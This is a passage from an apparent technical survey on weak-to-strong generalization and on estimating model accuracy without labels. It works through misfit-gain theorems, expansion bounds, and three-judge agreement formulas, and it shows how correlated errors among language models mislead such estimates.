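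A developer may even be wrong about which tasks people can check. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task on which pretrained models do far better than people. Five annotators produced labels that were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test examples. A developer who took that consistency as proof that people could do the task would treat the labels as true. Her figure for the model's accuracy before the data changed would then be unreliable, and so would any agreement-line estimate or critic's bound she calculated from it.

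## Theorems that turn disagreement into improvement

Agreement lines and the critic's bound both use true labels for some older or easier data. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that under certain conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount of their disagreement. A developer who knew that the conditions held could calculate this minimum improvement from the weak labels alone.

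### A student that gets as close as it can

The theorem covers tasks where the answer is a number. Suppose the programmer scores how dangerous each patch is, and the model learns from her scores. Misfit is then the average squared difference between the model's scores and hers.

Training selects one scoring rule from a class, the set of all rules the student could learn. The class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. For example, developers often keep a pretrained model's internal features fixed and train only a new linear output layer. A weighted average of two linear layers is another linear layer, so this class is convex. The projection of the weak labels onto the class is the member with the smallest misfit.

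Charikar and colleagues assume that the class is convex, that it contains the truth, and that training finds the projection. They then prove that

**student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit**

where both errors are average squared distances from the truth.

With only two patches, any pair of scores is a point in the plane. Suppose the student can give the first patch any score but must give the second a score of 0, so its class is the horizontal axis. The supervisor's scores are (1, 2). The closest point on the axis is (1, 0), which is therefore the student. The squared distance between them, 2² = 4, is the misfit. (Averaging over the two patches would halve every figure in this example.)

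If the truth is (3, 0), the supervisor's error is 2² + 2² = 8 and the student's is 2² = 4. The student's error is lower by 4, which equals the misfit. This equality follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the three points form a right triangle with the right angle at the student.

The general proof works for any number of inputs. Let W be the weak labels, S the student's answers and T the truth. For two lists A and B, let ⟨A, B⟩ be the average product of their matching entries, and let |A|² = ⟨A, A⟩.

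1. Since W − T = (W − S) + (S − T), expanding the square gives |W − T|² = |W − S|² + |S − T|² + 2⟨W − S, S − T⟩.
2. Take a small step from S toward T, to S + t(T − S), where t is between 0 and 1. This point is a weighted average of S and T, so it is in the class.
3. S is the member closest to W, so the new point can't be closer: |W − S − t(T − S)|² ≥ |W − S|².
4. Expanding this and dividing by t gives 2⟨W − S, S − T⟩ + t|T − S|² ≥ 0.
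5. As t shrinks to zero, the second term disappears, so ⟨W − S, S − T⟩ can't be negative. Dropping it from step 1 leaves |W − T|² ≥ |W − S|² + |S − T|², which is the theorem.

The gain can be larger than the misfit if the class has a boundary. If the student could only score the first patch between 2 and 5, the closest point to (1, 2) would be (2, 0). The misfit would be 5, but the error would fall from 8 to 1, a gain of 7.

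### When the truth lies outside the class

If the truth is instead at (3, 1.5), which is not on the horizontal axis, the supervisor's error is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25 and the student's is 2² + 1.5² = 6.25. The student is worse by 2, although the misfit is still 4. In general, if the truth is at height h, the gain is 4 − 4h, so the student is better than the supervisor if h is below 1 and worse if it is above 1. The developer sees the same two points, (1, 2) and (1, 0), in every case.

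Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for when the truth lies outside the class. If the best member of the class has an average squared error of ε, the inequality has an extra term of order √ε, plus terms that shrink as the number of training examples grows. In this example ε is 2.25, and the inequalities in their proof give an upper limit of 16.9 on the student's error. The supervisor's error is only 4.25, so this doesn't guarantee that the student improves on the supervisor. The result is useful only if the truth is very close to the class.

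A developer can make the class convex by choosing which parts of the model to train, and can check whether training has reached the smallest misfit. But she needs true labels to verify that the class contains the truth or comes close to it.

In experiments with artificial data, gain and misfit were almost equal. The researchers then swapped the two models, so that the one with worse internal features learned from the better one. The misfit now matched the student's loss instead of its gain. The same thing happened without a swap when they reduced the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250. With so little data, the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one. A developer therefore can't assume that misfit means improvement just because the student is larger.

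The researchers also tested three datasets in which models predict properties of molecules, such as solubility, with eight supervisors for each. The student's error should, by the theorem, be at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. It was higher than this limit in all 24 reported averages, so the gain was smaller than the misfit. The limit was negative in five cases, which is impossible for a squared error. The limits were still useful for ranking supervisors, since the one with the lowest limit produced the best student on two of the three datasets. But calculating the limit requires knowing the supervisor's true error.

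### Single patches and new data

Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only an average improvement. Suppose the student must give two patches the same score, the true scores are (2, 2), and the supervisor's scores are (2, 0). The student's closest match to the supervisor is (1, 1). The total squared error falls from 4 to 2, and this gain of 2 equals the misfit, which is the squared distance between the student's and supervisor's scores. The student moves halfway to the truth on the second patch but makes a new error on the first, where the supervisor was exactly right.

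A change in the data can make the student worse than the supervisor. If 90% of new patches are like the first one and 10% are like the second, the supervisor's average squared error is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, while the student's is 1. The truth is still in the class, but the student is no longer the projection, because a different score would now fit the weak labels better.

The developer can restore the guarantee by asking the programmer to score new patches and retraining the student on those scores. The student then gives both kinds of patch a score of 1.8, and its error is 0.04. The gain of 0.36 again equals the misfit. This requires no true labels, but the programmer must be able to score the new patches, and the truth must still lie in the student's class.

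### From scores to yes-or-no answers

The theorem doesn't apply to definite verdicts, because it requires a convex class and a class of definite verdicts with more than one member isn't convex. If "safe" is 0 and "flawed" is 1, their average is one half, which is not a verdict. If the theorem did apply, it would guarantee a gain of at least the disagreement rate D, because D is the average squared difference between two lists of these verdicts. Every disagreement would then have to be a correction (q = 1).

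Probabilities avoid this problem. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the theorem to a family of loss functions called Bregman divergences, which includes squared error. Another member, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one probability p is from another, r:

**KL(p‖r) = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))**

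It is zero when p = r, but KL(p‖r) and KL(r‖p) usually differ. Suppose again that the class is convex and contains the truth, and that training minimizes the average of KL(student‖supervisor). Then, averaged over all inputs,

**KL(truth‖student) ≤ KL(truth‖supervisor) − KL(student‖supervisor)**

Ordinary training minimizes the forward KL, KL(supervisor‖student). The theorem requires the reverse KL, KL(student‖supervisor), because the Pythagorean argument works only for a projection in that direction.

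For example, suppose two patches each have a 99% chance of being flawed. The supervisor gives them probabilities of 50% and 99%, and the student must give both the same probability. The class of such students is convex and contains the truth. Forward training averages the supervisor's probabilities, while reverse training averages their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The table shows each misfit in the direction used for training.

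| Training loss | Student's probability | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 74.5% | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Reverse KL | 90.9% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Both students improve, but only the reverse-trained one improves by as much as its misfit.

The two losses also differ when the supervisor is unsure. If the supervisor gives a probability of 50% and the student gives 99%, the penalty is 1.61 with forward KL and 0.64 with reverse KL. If the supervisor gives 99% and the student gives 50%, the penalties swap. Reverse training therefore leaves the student freer where the supervisor is unsure and keeps it closer to the supervisor's answer where the supervisor is confident. This helps if the supervisor's confident answers are usually right, but it strengthens the effect of confident mistakes.

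Standard classifiers don't quite meet the convexity condition either. Their linear output layer produces log-odds, which a further function converts into probabilities. If you average the probabilities from two such classifiers, usually no single classifier of the same kind can produce the result. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train k output layers and use a weighted average of their probabilities, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

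They tested the method with 100 output layers, using GPT-2 to supervise larger models of the same series on four language datasets. Larger students had more misfit and lower test loss, but the misfit consistently exceeded the gain. One important reason was that the truth lay outside the class, since even strong models trained on true labels had a substantial loss. Gain and misfit matched more closely when the researchers scored both models against the best strong model's answers instead of the truth, but a developer needs to know the gain relative to the truth. The theorem also concerns loss, so it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

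Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved the inequality for reverse KL. They compared reverse KL with forward KL on two datasets of human preferences, using six pairs of GPT-2 models for each. Reverse KL produced the more accurate student in all 12 settings. But in two of them, students trained with reverse losses were less accurate than their supervisors. The researchers suggest that the theorem's assumptions may fail for complex language models trained on limited data.

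The researchers also swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of the weak labels. With 30% swapped, a GPT-2-Medium student supervised by GPT-2-Base was 90.0% accurate with reverse KL and 81.7% with forward KL. With 50% swapped, forward KL did better, at 54.0% against 45.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the reversal is consistent with their warning that reverse KL can make a student overconfident in wrong answers when the labels are very noisy.

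Yao and colleagues also give an exact condition for lower loss that doesn't require a convex class. When each input has one right answer, the condition is that

**average of ln(student's probability for the right answer / supervisor's probability for the right answer) > 0**

Checking this condition requires the right answers.

### Why removing disagreement removes the gain

The same group proved a different kind of limit in another paper. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure errors and disagreement with KL divergence and show that

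**|student error − supervisor error| ≤ C × √disagreement**

where C is a positive constant. If disagreement is zero, the student can be neither better nor worse than its supervisor. The result assumes that neither model ever gives an answer a probability of zero, which a developer can check without true labels. But it doesn't show whether the student has improved or become worse.

This limit doesn't contradict the misfit theorem, where misfit is the disagreement that remains after the student fits the weak labels as closely as its class allows. If the student in the first plane example could give the second patch any score, it would copy the supervisor's scores of (1, 2), and both misfit and gain would be zero.

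A developer also can't improve the student just by making it disagree more. A student at (−1, 0) has a misfit of 8, twice that of the student at (1, 0). If the truth is (3, 0), the student at (−1, 0) has an error of 16, twice the supervisor's. The theorem doesn't apply to this student because it isn't the member of its class closest to the supervisor.

The plane also shows how overtraining can happen. Suppose the student can learn any pair of scores but learns the first much faster than the second. It starts at (0, 0), and each training step closes half of the remaining gap to the supervisor's first score and 5% of the gap to the second. The table shows its progress for two possible truths.

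| Training steps | Misfit | Error if the truth is (3, 0) | Error if the truth is (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 9.00 | 11.25 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 6.26 | 8.21 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 4.33 | 5.22 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 5.65 | 4.05 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 7.41 | 4.12 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 8.00 | 4.25 |

If the truth is (3, 0), the student should stop after about five steps, before it has learned much of the supervisor's mistake on the second patch. If the truth is (3, 1.5), stopping then would be too early, because most of the second score is correct. The misfit is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

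Yao and colleagues saw this kind of decline in language models. With more passes through the training data, students' accuracy moved toward that of their supervisors. GPT-2-XL eventually became less accurate than its much smaller supervisor, GPT-2-Base, which was 90.95% accurate. The simulations in *From Linear to Nonlinear* showed a similar pattern, with correction early in training and harm later.

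Yao and colleagues prove that the student's calibration error can differ from the supervisor's by at most 2√(1 − e^(−disagreement)), on a scale from 0 to 2. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor will therefore also be badly calibrated, and its stated confidence would be a poor basis for estimating q.

### Averaging over many possible supervisors

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate misfit to gain without assuming that the class is convex or contains the truth. They consider the average outcome over many hypothetical repetitions of the whole process. Each repetition uses new training data and new random choices, and produces a supervisor and a student. They then average the supervisors' answers across all repetitions that end with the same student.

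Call this average M, and let S be the student they share. For squared error, the supervisors' average error splits into two parts:

**average of |W − T|² = |M − T|² + average of |W − M|²**

The supervisors' average error is the sum of bias, the error that remains after averaging their answers, and variance, the scatter of individual supervisors around their average, M. If the student's answers equal M, the bias is the student's error and the variance is the average misfit between the student and the supervisors. The student's average gain then equals the average misfit, because the student keeps the bias but removes the variance.

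Suppose the supervisor is equally likely to be the point (1, 2) or (1, −2) in the plane, and the student is (1, 0) either way. The truth is (3, 1.5), which is outside the class. With the first supervisor, the student's error is 2 higher than the supervisor's, as before. With the second, the supervisor's error is 16.25 and the student's is 6.25, an improvement of 10. The average improvement is 4, which equals the misfit. But a developer whose only supervisor is (1, 2) still ends up with a student that is worse than its supervisor.

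If the student doesn't equal M, the bound has an extra term. Averaged over all repetitions,

**student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + 2√(student error × squared distance from S to M)**

In one example, a form of linear regression, Xu and colleagues prove that this extra term disappears when the student is large enough, while the misfit stays above zero.

Comparing S with M requires many supervisors but no true labels for the new inputs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that M generally can't be computed in practice and suggest approximating it by combining several supervisors. A developer could ask more programmers to review the patches. But if they all distrusted long patches, M would include that mistake, and the student would keep it.

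### Correct labels around a wrong one

Unlike the theorems so far, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses the similarity between inputs. It shows that a student that gives similar inputs the same answer can overrule a wrong label if enough similar inputs are labeled correctly.

They analyze inputs with the same true label separately, such as all patches that are really flawed. Among these, let α be the share that the supervisor gets wrong, which must be below one half, and let D be the disagreement rate. Each input has a set of neighbors, such as paraphrases of a text. The student is robust on an input if it gives the input and all its neighbors the same answer. Let ρ be the share of inputs on which it isn't robust.

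The proof depends on a condition called expansion. Let U be the set of correctly labeled inputs on which some possible student is both right and robust. Whenever U contains more than a minimum share m of the correctly labeled inputs, it must be true that

**share of wrongly labeled inputs with a neighbor in U > c × share of correctly labeled inputs in U**

A larger c means that more of the wrong labels have correct labels nearby.

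The argument is simplest when the student is robust everywhere and there are two possible answers. Let g be the share of correctly labeled inputs on which the student is right, and b the share of wrongly labeled inputs on which it is right.

1. By expansion, at least a share cg of the wrongly labeled inputs have a neighbor that the student gets right.
2. The neighbor has the same true label and gets the same answer, so the student is right on these inputs too. Therefore b ≥ cg.
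3. Disagreements are new errors plus corrections: D = (1 − α)(1 − g) + αb.
4. The student's error is new errors plus shared errors: (1 − α)(1 − g) + α(1 − b) = D + α − 2αb.

Steps 2 and 3 set a minimum for b, so step 4 sets a maximum for the student's error. With the allowance for inputs on which the student isn't robust, the bound is

**student error ≤ [D − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ] / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα)**

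The bound holds if the share of inputs on which the student either disagrees with the supervisor or isn't robust is at most 1 − m − α. When c is 0, the bound is D + α, which holds for any student. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that treat a few neighbors differently. It needs a stricter form of expansion, one that must still hold when a small share of the links between neighbors is ignored.

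They tested the bound on movie reviews. The supervisor was a simple rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if the reverse was true. The student was a linear classifier that used a pretrained language model's features. To measure expansion, the researchers followed these steps:

1. Use the true labels to separate the reviews that the rule got right from those it got wrong.
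2. For each wrongly labeled review, generate a paraphrase that the rule labels correctly.
3. Train a student and find the share of these paraphrases that it gets right.
4. Divide this by the share of correctly labeled reviews that the student gets right.
5. Repeat with other training samples and use the smallest ratio as c.

The table gives the worst disagreement and error rates from five training runs.

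| True label of the reviews | Supervisor's error (α) | Disagreement (D) | Expansion (c) | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 0.848 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 0.497 | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly indicated that the student would improve on negative reviews but didn't guarantee improvement on positive ones. The student disagreed with the supervisor far more often on positive reviews, where it did slightly worse than the supervisor. The published bounds match the formula with ρ at or very near zero, so they barely account for reviews on which the student isn't robust.

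A developer can measure ρ without true labels by checking whether the student gives paraphrases the same answer. But she needs true labels to measure α, c and this version of D, because she has to group inputs by their correct answer. For α and c, she must also know where the supervisor was wrong. Even with labels, the measured c may be too high, because finding the set U with the least expansion is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues therefore checked only the sets produced by the students they trained.

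The condition can easily fail for the programmer's patches. If she distrusts every long patch, she mislabels a long, safe one and also the patches most similar to it, because they are long too. Few correct labels are then close enough to correct the mistake, and c is close to zero. Similarity is also a poor guide to whether code is safe. Changing one character can turn a safe patch into a flawed one, and if the two count as neighbors, a student that gets both right isn't robust on either.

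A related theorem bounds the student's error on inputs that the supervisor leaves unlabeled, provided they have enough neighbors among both the correctly and the wrongly labeled inputs. On reviews that the rule couldn't classify, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, within the bounds of 37% and 33%. To cover patches that the programmer can't judge at all, the theorem would require enough similar patches that she can judge.

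### Inputs with both easy and hard clues

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, apply the same reasoning to clues of different difficulty. Suppose some flawed patches contain an easy clue, a call to a function known to be unsafe, which the programmer notices. Others contain a hard clue, code that lets two processes change the same data at once, which she can't recognize. She labels patches with both flaws correctly because of the easy clue. The student can learn the hard clue from these patches and then recognize it where it is the only clue. Shin and colleagues call the share of inputs with both kinds of clue the overlap density.

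Their bound covers inputs that have only the hard clue and share the same true label:

**student error ≤ D_hard + e − 2ce(1 − D_overlap − ρ)**

Here e is the supervisor's error on these inputs and D_hard is the disagreement rate on them. D_overlap is the disagreement rate on inputs that have both clues and that the supervisor labeled correctly, and ρ is the share of those on which the student isn't robust. The constant c measures how well the inputs with both clues expand to the wrongly labeled inputs that have only the hard clue. If e is 45%, D_hard is 40%, D_overlap is 5%, ρ is zero and c is 0.8, the student's error is at most 16.6%. Calculating the bound requires true labels, since e, c and the groups of inputs depend on them.

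Shin and colleagues also propose a method that finds inputs with both clues and needs no true labels. It first assumes that inputs on which the supervisor has low confidence have only the hard clue. From the remaining inputs, it then selects those whose features are most similar to those of the low-confidence inputs. It sets the cutoffs for confidence and similarity automatically, at points where the scores change abruptly. The researchers prove that the second step works well when the inputs form simple clusters, but it becomes less reliable as the data become noisier or have more features.

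They tested the method on 19 of EleutherAI's language datasets, with the same supervisor and student models. Students generally became more accurate as the share of selected inputs in their training data rose. A student could do worse than its supervisor if there were too few such inputs or the selection was unreliable. In a simulation, students with little overlap in their training data did worse than the supervisor even on inputs with only easy clues, because they had learned from bad labels on hard inputs.

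The method would fail if the programmer were confidently wrong about long patches. It would classify long patches as ones she can judge, and could select them as good training examples if their features resembled those of the hard patches. The student would then learn her distrust of long patches along with the intended clue, and might do no better than she does, as happened in some of Liu, Dong and Lei's experiments.

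## Comparing several models, and the problem of shared mistakes

The theorems about misfit and expansion rely on conditions that a developer can't check without true labels. A third set of answers can sometimes make up for missing labels. If three judges make independent mistakes, how often they agree with one another determines how accurate each one is.

### Three judges with independent errors

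Suppose a developer has verdicts on the same patches from three judges: a strong model that has not yet learned from the programmer, an outside model from another company, and the programmer herself. Call their accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃. On a two-answer task, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then

agreement of judges 1 and 2 = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

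Let m₁₂ be twice this agreement rate minus one. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

m₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The other two pairs follow the same rule. Multiplying m₁₂ by m₁₃ and dividing by m₂₃ cancels everything that involves judges 2 and 3, which leaves

**(2a₁ − 1)² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃**

If the three accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, the developer will observe these rates:

| Pair | Agreement | m |
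|---|---|---|
| Strong model and outside model | 74% | 0.48 |
| Strong model and programmer | 66% | 0.32 |
| Outside model and programmer | 62% | 0.24 |

For the strong model, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. Swapping the judges in the formula gives 80% for the outside model and 70% for the programmer. The square root could also be −0.8, because judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree just as often, so the developer must assume that most of the judges are better than chance.

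Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates of people who record facts about patients when the true answers are unknown. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, estimates each observer's error rates from it, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, solved the three-judge case directly from agreement rates, as described above. They also tested related methods on two real-world datasets, and the estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. One dataset came from a system that sorts phrases into categories such as cities and foods. Its classifiers used different evidence, such as a phrase's spelling or the words around it, which makes independent mistakes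 more plausible.

The formula above requires judges' errors to be independent across all patches, while Dawid and Skene require independence only among patches with the same true answer. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, objects that the direct solution confuses these two kinds of independence. The difference matters when flawed patches are harder to judge than safe ones. Suppose half of the patches are flawed, and three models each recognize 70% of the flawed ones and 90% of the safe ones, with independent errors within each group. Each model is 80% accurate. But their errors cluster on the flawed patches, so each pair agrees on 70% of all patches instead of the 68% expected if errors were independent across all patches, and the formula overestimates each model's accuracy as 81.6%.

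Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, correct for this by also using how often each model gives each answer. Count "flawed" as +1 and "safe" as −1, and let μ be a model's average answer. If errors are independent among patches with the same true answer, then

**m₁₂ − μ₁μ₂ = (1 − b²)(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)**

where b is the share of flawed patches minus the share of safe ones, and π is a model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on flawed patches and on safe ones. In the example, μ is −0.2 and b is 0, so the left side is 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36 and π is 80%, which is correct. Two further formulas then recover the separate accuracies of 70% and 90%. If the developer doesn't know b, she can estimate it from how the answers of three models vary together. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square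 root of the number of unlabeled patches.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, shows how well comparing models can work when a developer builds them to be independent. He trained small neural networks to predict from US census records whether a person had a job. Each network learned from different people and a different set of three facts about them, and the networks' errors were almost uncorrelated. The published counts for 20,000 records are enough to work out three networks' accuracies and compare two ways of estimating those accuracies without labels.

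| Network | True accuracy | Estimate assuming independence | Agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Second | 69.3% | 69.3% | 78.7% |
| Third | 70.9% | 71.6% | 79.6% |

Using the majority vote as an answer key overstated the two weaker networks' accuracy by about 9 points, because they often outvoted the best network when both were wrong. The estimates that assumed independence were off by less than 1 point.

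This approach has an important advantage over agreement lines when the data change. The developer can apply it directly to the new patches, without labels for the old ones or the assumption that an old relationship still holds. She does need independence on the new patches.

### When the student copies its supervisor

Suppose the developer trains the strong model on the programmer's verdicts. Its accuracy remains 90%, but it learns some of her mistakes, so both are wrong on 5% of patches instead of 3%. Their agreement rises from 66% to 70%, and m₁₃ rises from 0.32 to 0.40. The other agreement rates stay the same.

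| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 90% | 94.7% |
| Outside model | 80% | 76.8% |
| Programmer | 70% | 72.4% |

The formula counts the extra agreement as accuracy, which raises the estimates for the two judges that share mistakes and lowers the estimate for the third. The estimated correction share q is 87%, while the true value is 83%.

The error also affects single cases. Suppose the student calls a patch flawed while the outside model and the programmer call it safe. If half of all patches are flawed and each judge is equally accurate on flawed and safe patches, the estimated accuracies imply a 67% chance that the student is right, but the true chance is 56% if the outside model's errors are independent of the other two judges'.

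A student trained on its supervisor's labels doesn't make errors independently of its supervisor. Burns and colleagues' experiments confirm this, as their students shared errors with their supervisors. Comparing the student with another student trained on the same programmer's labels, instead of with the programmer herself, doesn't help, since both students may have learned the same mistakes.

Platanios and colleagues also propose a method for judges whose errors are dependent. With N judges, there are 2^N − 1 unknown error rates, including the rate at which each possible group errs together, but only 2^N − N − 1 agreement rates. There are N more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many solutions fit. The method chooses the one in which errors are as close to independent as possible. In the copying example, however, the three wrong estimates fit the observed agreement rates perfectly with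 fully independent errors, so the method would choose them too.

### What the agreement rates can expose

If copying raised the student's agreement with the programmer above 75% while everything else stayed the same, the formula would give the student an impossible accuracy of more than 100%. At 80% agreement, the highest rate their accuracies allow, the estimate would be 105%. Any agreement between 66% and 75% would produce a believable overestimate.

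Another estimator in this family can give an imaginary number, as it did in one test in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023). Corrada-Emmanuel also uses a stricter check for dependent errors. The share of correct answers on a finite test is always a ratio of whole numbers, so if the estimate contains a square root that doesn't simplify to such a ratio, the errors were not exactly independent on that test. Some judges with correlated errors still pass this check, and failing it doesn't show whether the dependence is large or only the slight correlation that chance produces in any finite sample.

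A fourth judge provides a more useful check. With four judges there are six agreement rates but only four accuracies to estimate, and independent errors would make three products equal:

**m₁₂ × m₃₄ = m₁₃ × m₂₄ = m₁₄ × m₂₃**

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) applies the same principle by comparing the results from all four possible trios. Suppose the developer adds a second outside model that is 75% accurate and makes independent errors. Before the student learns from the programmer, all three products are 0.096. Afterward, the product that includes the student's agreement with the programmer rises to 0.12. The student's estimated accuracy is now 94.7% in trios that include the programmer and 90% in the trio with the two outside models.

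The conflict shows that some pair shares mistakes, but not which pair. The student could be 90% accurate and share mistakes with the programmer, or it could be 94.7% accurate while the two outside models share mistakes with each other. All four lists of verdicts can fit both explanations equally well. The developer would suspect the student because she knows how she trained it, which she couldn't learn from the verdicts.

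With many judges, patterns in these products can reveal groups of similar judges. In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) assume that the judges in each group are imperfect copies of one hidden "teacher". They score each pair of judges by adding up how far products like the ones above depart from equality, and put two judges in the same group if their score is high. They then treat the hidden teachers as the independent judges.

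They tested this on a competition to find cancer mutations in genome data, with answers from more than a hundred programs built by laboratories around the world. High scores reliably identified the pairs that were dependent according to the true labels. Combining the programs with this method gave error rates of 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8% on three datasets, compared with 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3% for a method that assumed independence. On the second dataset, the best single program had a lower error rate than either method, at 1.8%.

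All these checks fail if every judge learned from the same teacher. Suppose three students match the programmer's verdicts on 90%, 80% and 70% of patches, and depart from them independently of one another. The pairs of students then agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of patches, as in the first example, and the formula again gives 90%, 80% and 70%. But these figures measure how often the students match her, not how often they are right. If she is right on 70% of patches and the students' departures are unrelated to her mistakes, their true accuracies are 66%, 62% and 58%.

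Adding more students of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem, since they would all fit the same pattern. Adding the programmer as a judge would help a little. The formula would estimate her accuracy at 100%, which a developer who knows she makes mistakes would recognize as wrong.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Choosing judges from different companies may not avoid these problems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard, Helm, and 349 on another, run by the company Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

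Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

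Kim and colleagues also graded models by their agreement with another model's answers. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, since shared errors counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit whenever they were right and the judge was wrong. A weak supervisor that grades its own student this way would count every correction as a mistake.

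These figures measure which wrong answer two models choose once both are wrong. On two-answer tasks there is only one wrong answer, so what matters is how often they are wrong on the same inputs. Goel and colleagues designed a measure of similarity that covers both cases, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

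Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same quality would reach. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, then for questions with k options

**chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)**

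A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and the maximum is 1. If we treat their verdicts as certain, the student and the programmer in the copying example agree on 70% of patches and chance agreement is 66%, so their similarity is 0.04/0.34, or about 0.12. The calculation needs true labels, because p₁ and p₂ refer to the correct option.

Goel and colleagues found that student models gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of it reflected the difference in accuracy between the two models. When the researchers controlled for that difference, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. A developer with some labeled data could use similarity to choose a supervisor, but the relationship is too weak to predict how much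 a particular student will gain.

The researchers then compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

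More recent models share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On RewardBench, a standard test for such judges, they were 91% to 93% accurate. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Among the study's six frontier models, those from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company.

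These averages show what would happen if a developer applied the three-judge formula to such models. The estimates below are approximate and treat all three as equally accurate. The second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, contains preferences that take safety into account.

| Dataset | True accuracy | Error correlation | Estimate assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 97% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 91% |

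True accuracy is 21 points lower on the second dataset, but the formula's estimate is only 6 points lower. A developer who used the formula to detect a harder set of tasks would miss most of the decline.

### Voting does not remove shared mistakes

If models made independent mistakes, a majority vote of many models would be far more accurate than any one of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a developer without the answer key wouldn't know which one was right.

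When the researchers grouped the models by how often they gave the same answers, the groups reflected ability more than which company made the models. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some shared errors came from flawed questions rather than a lack of knowledge. Some of the hardest questions referred to documents that the models had not received, and one had a misprint in an answer option.

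Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each example, and their majority served as the true answer. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

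**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)**

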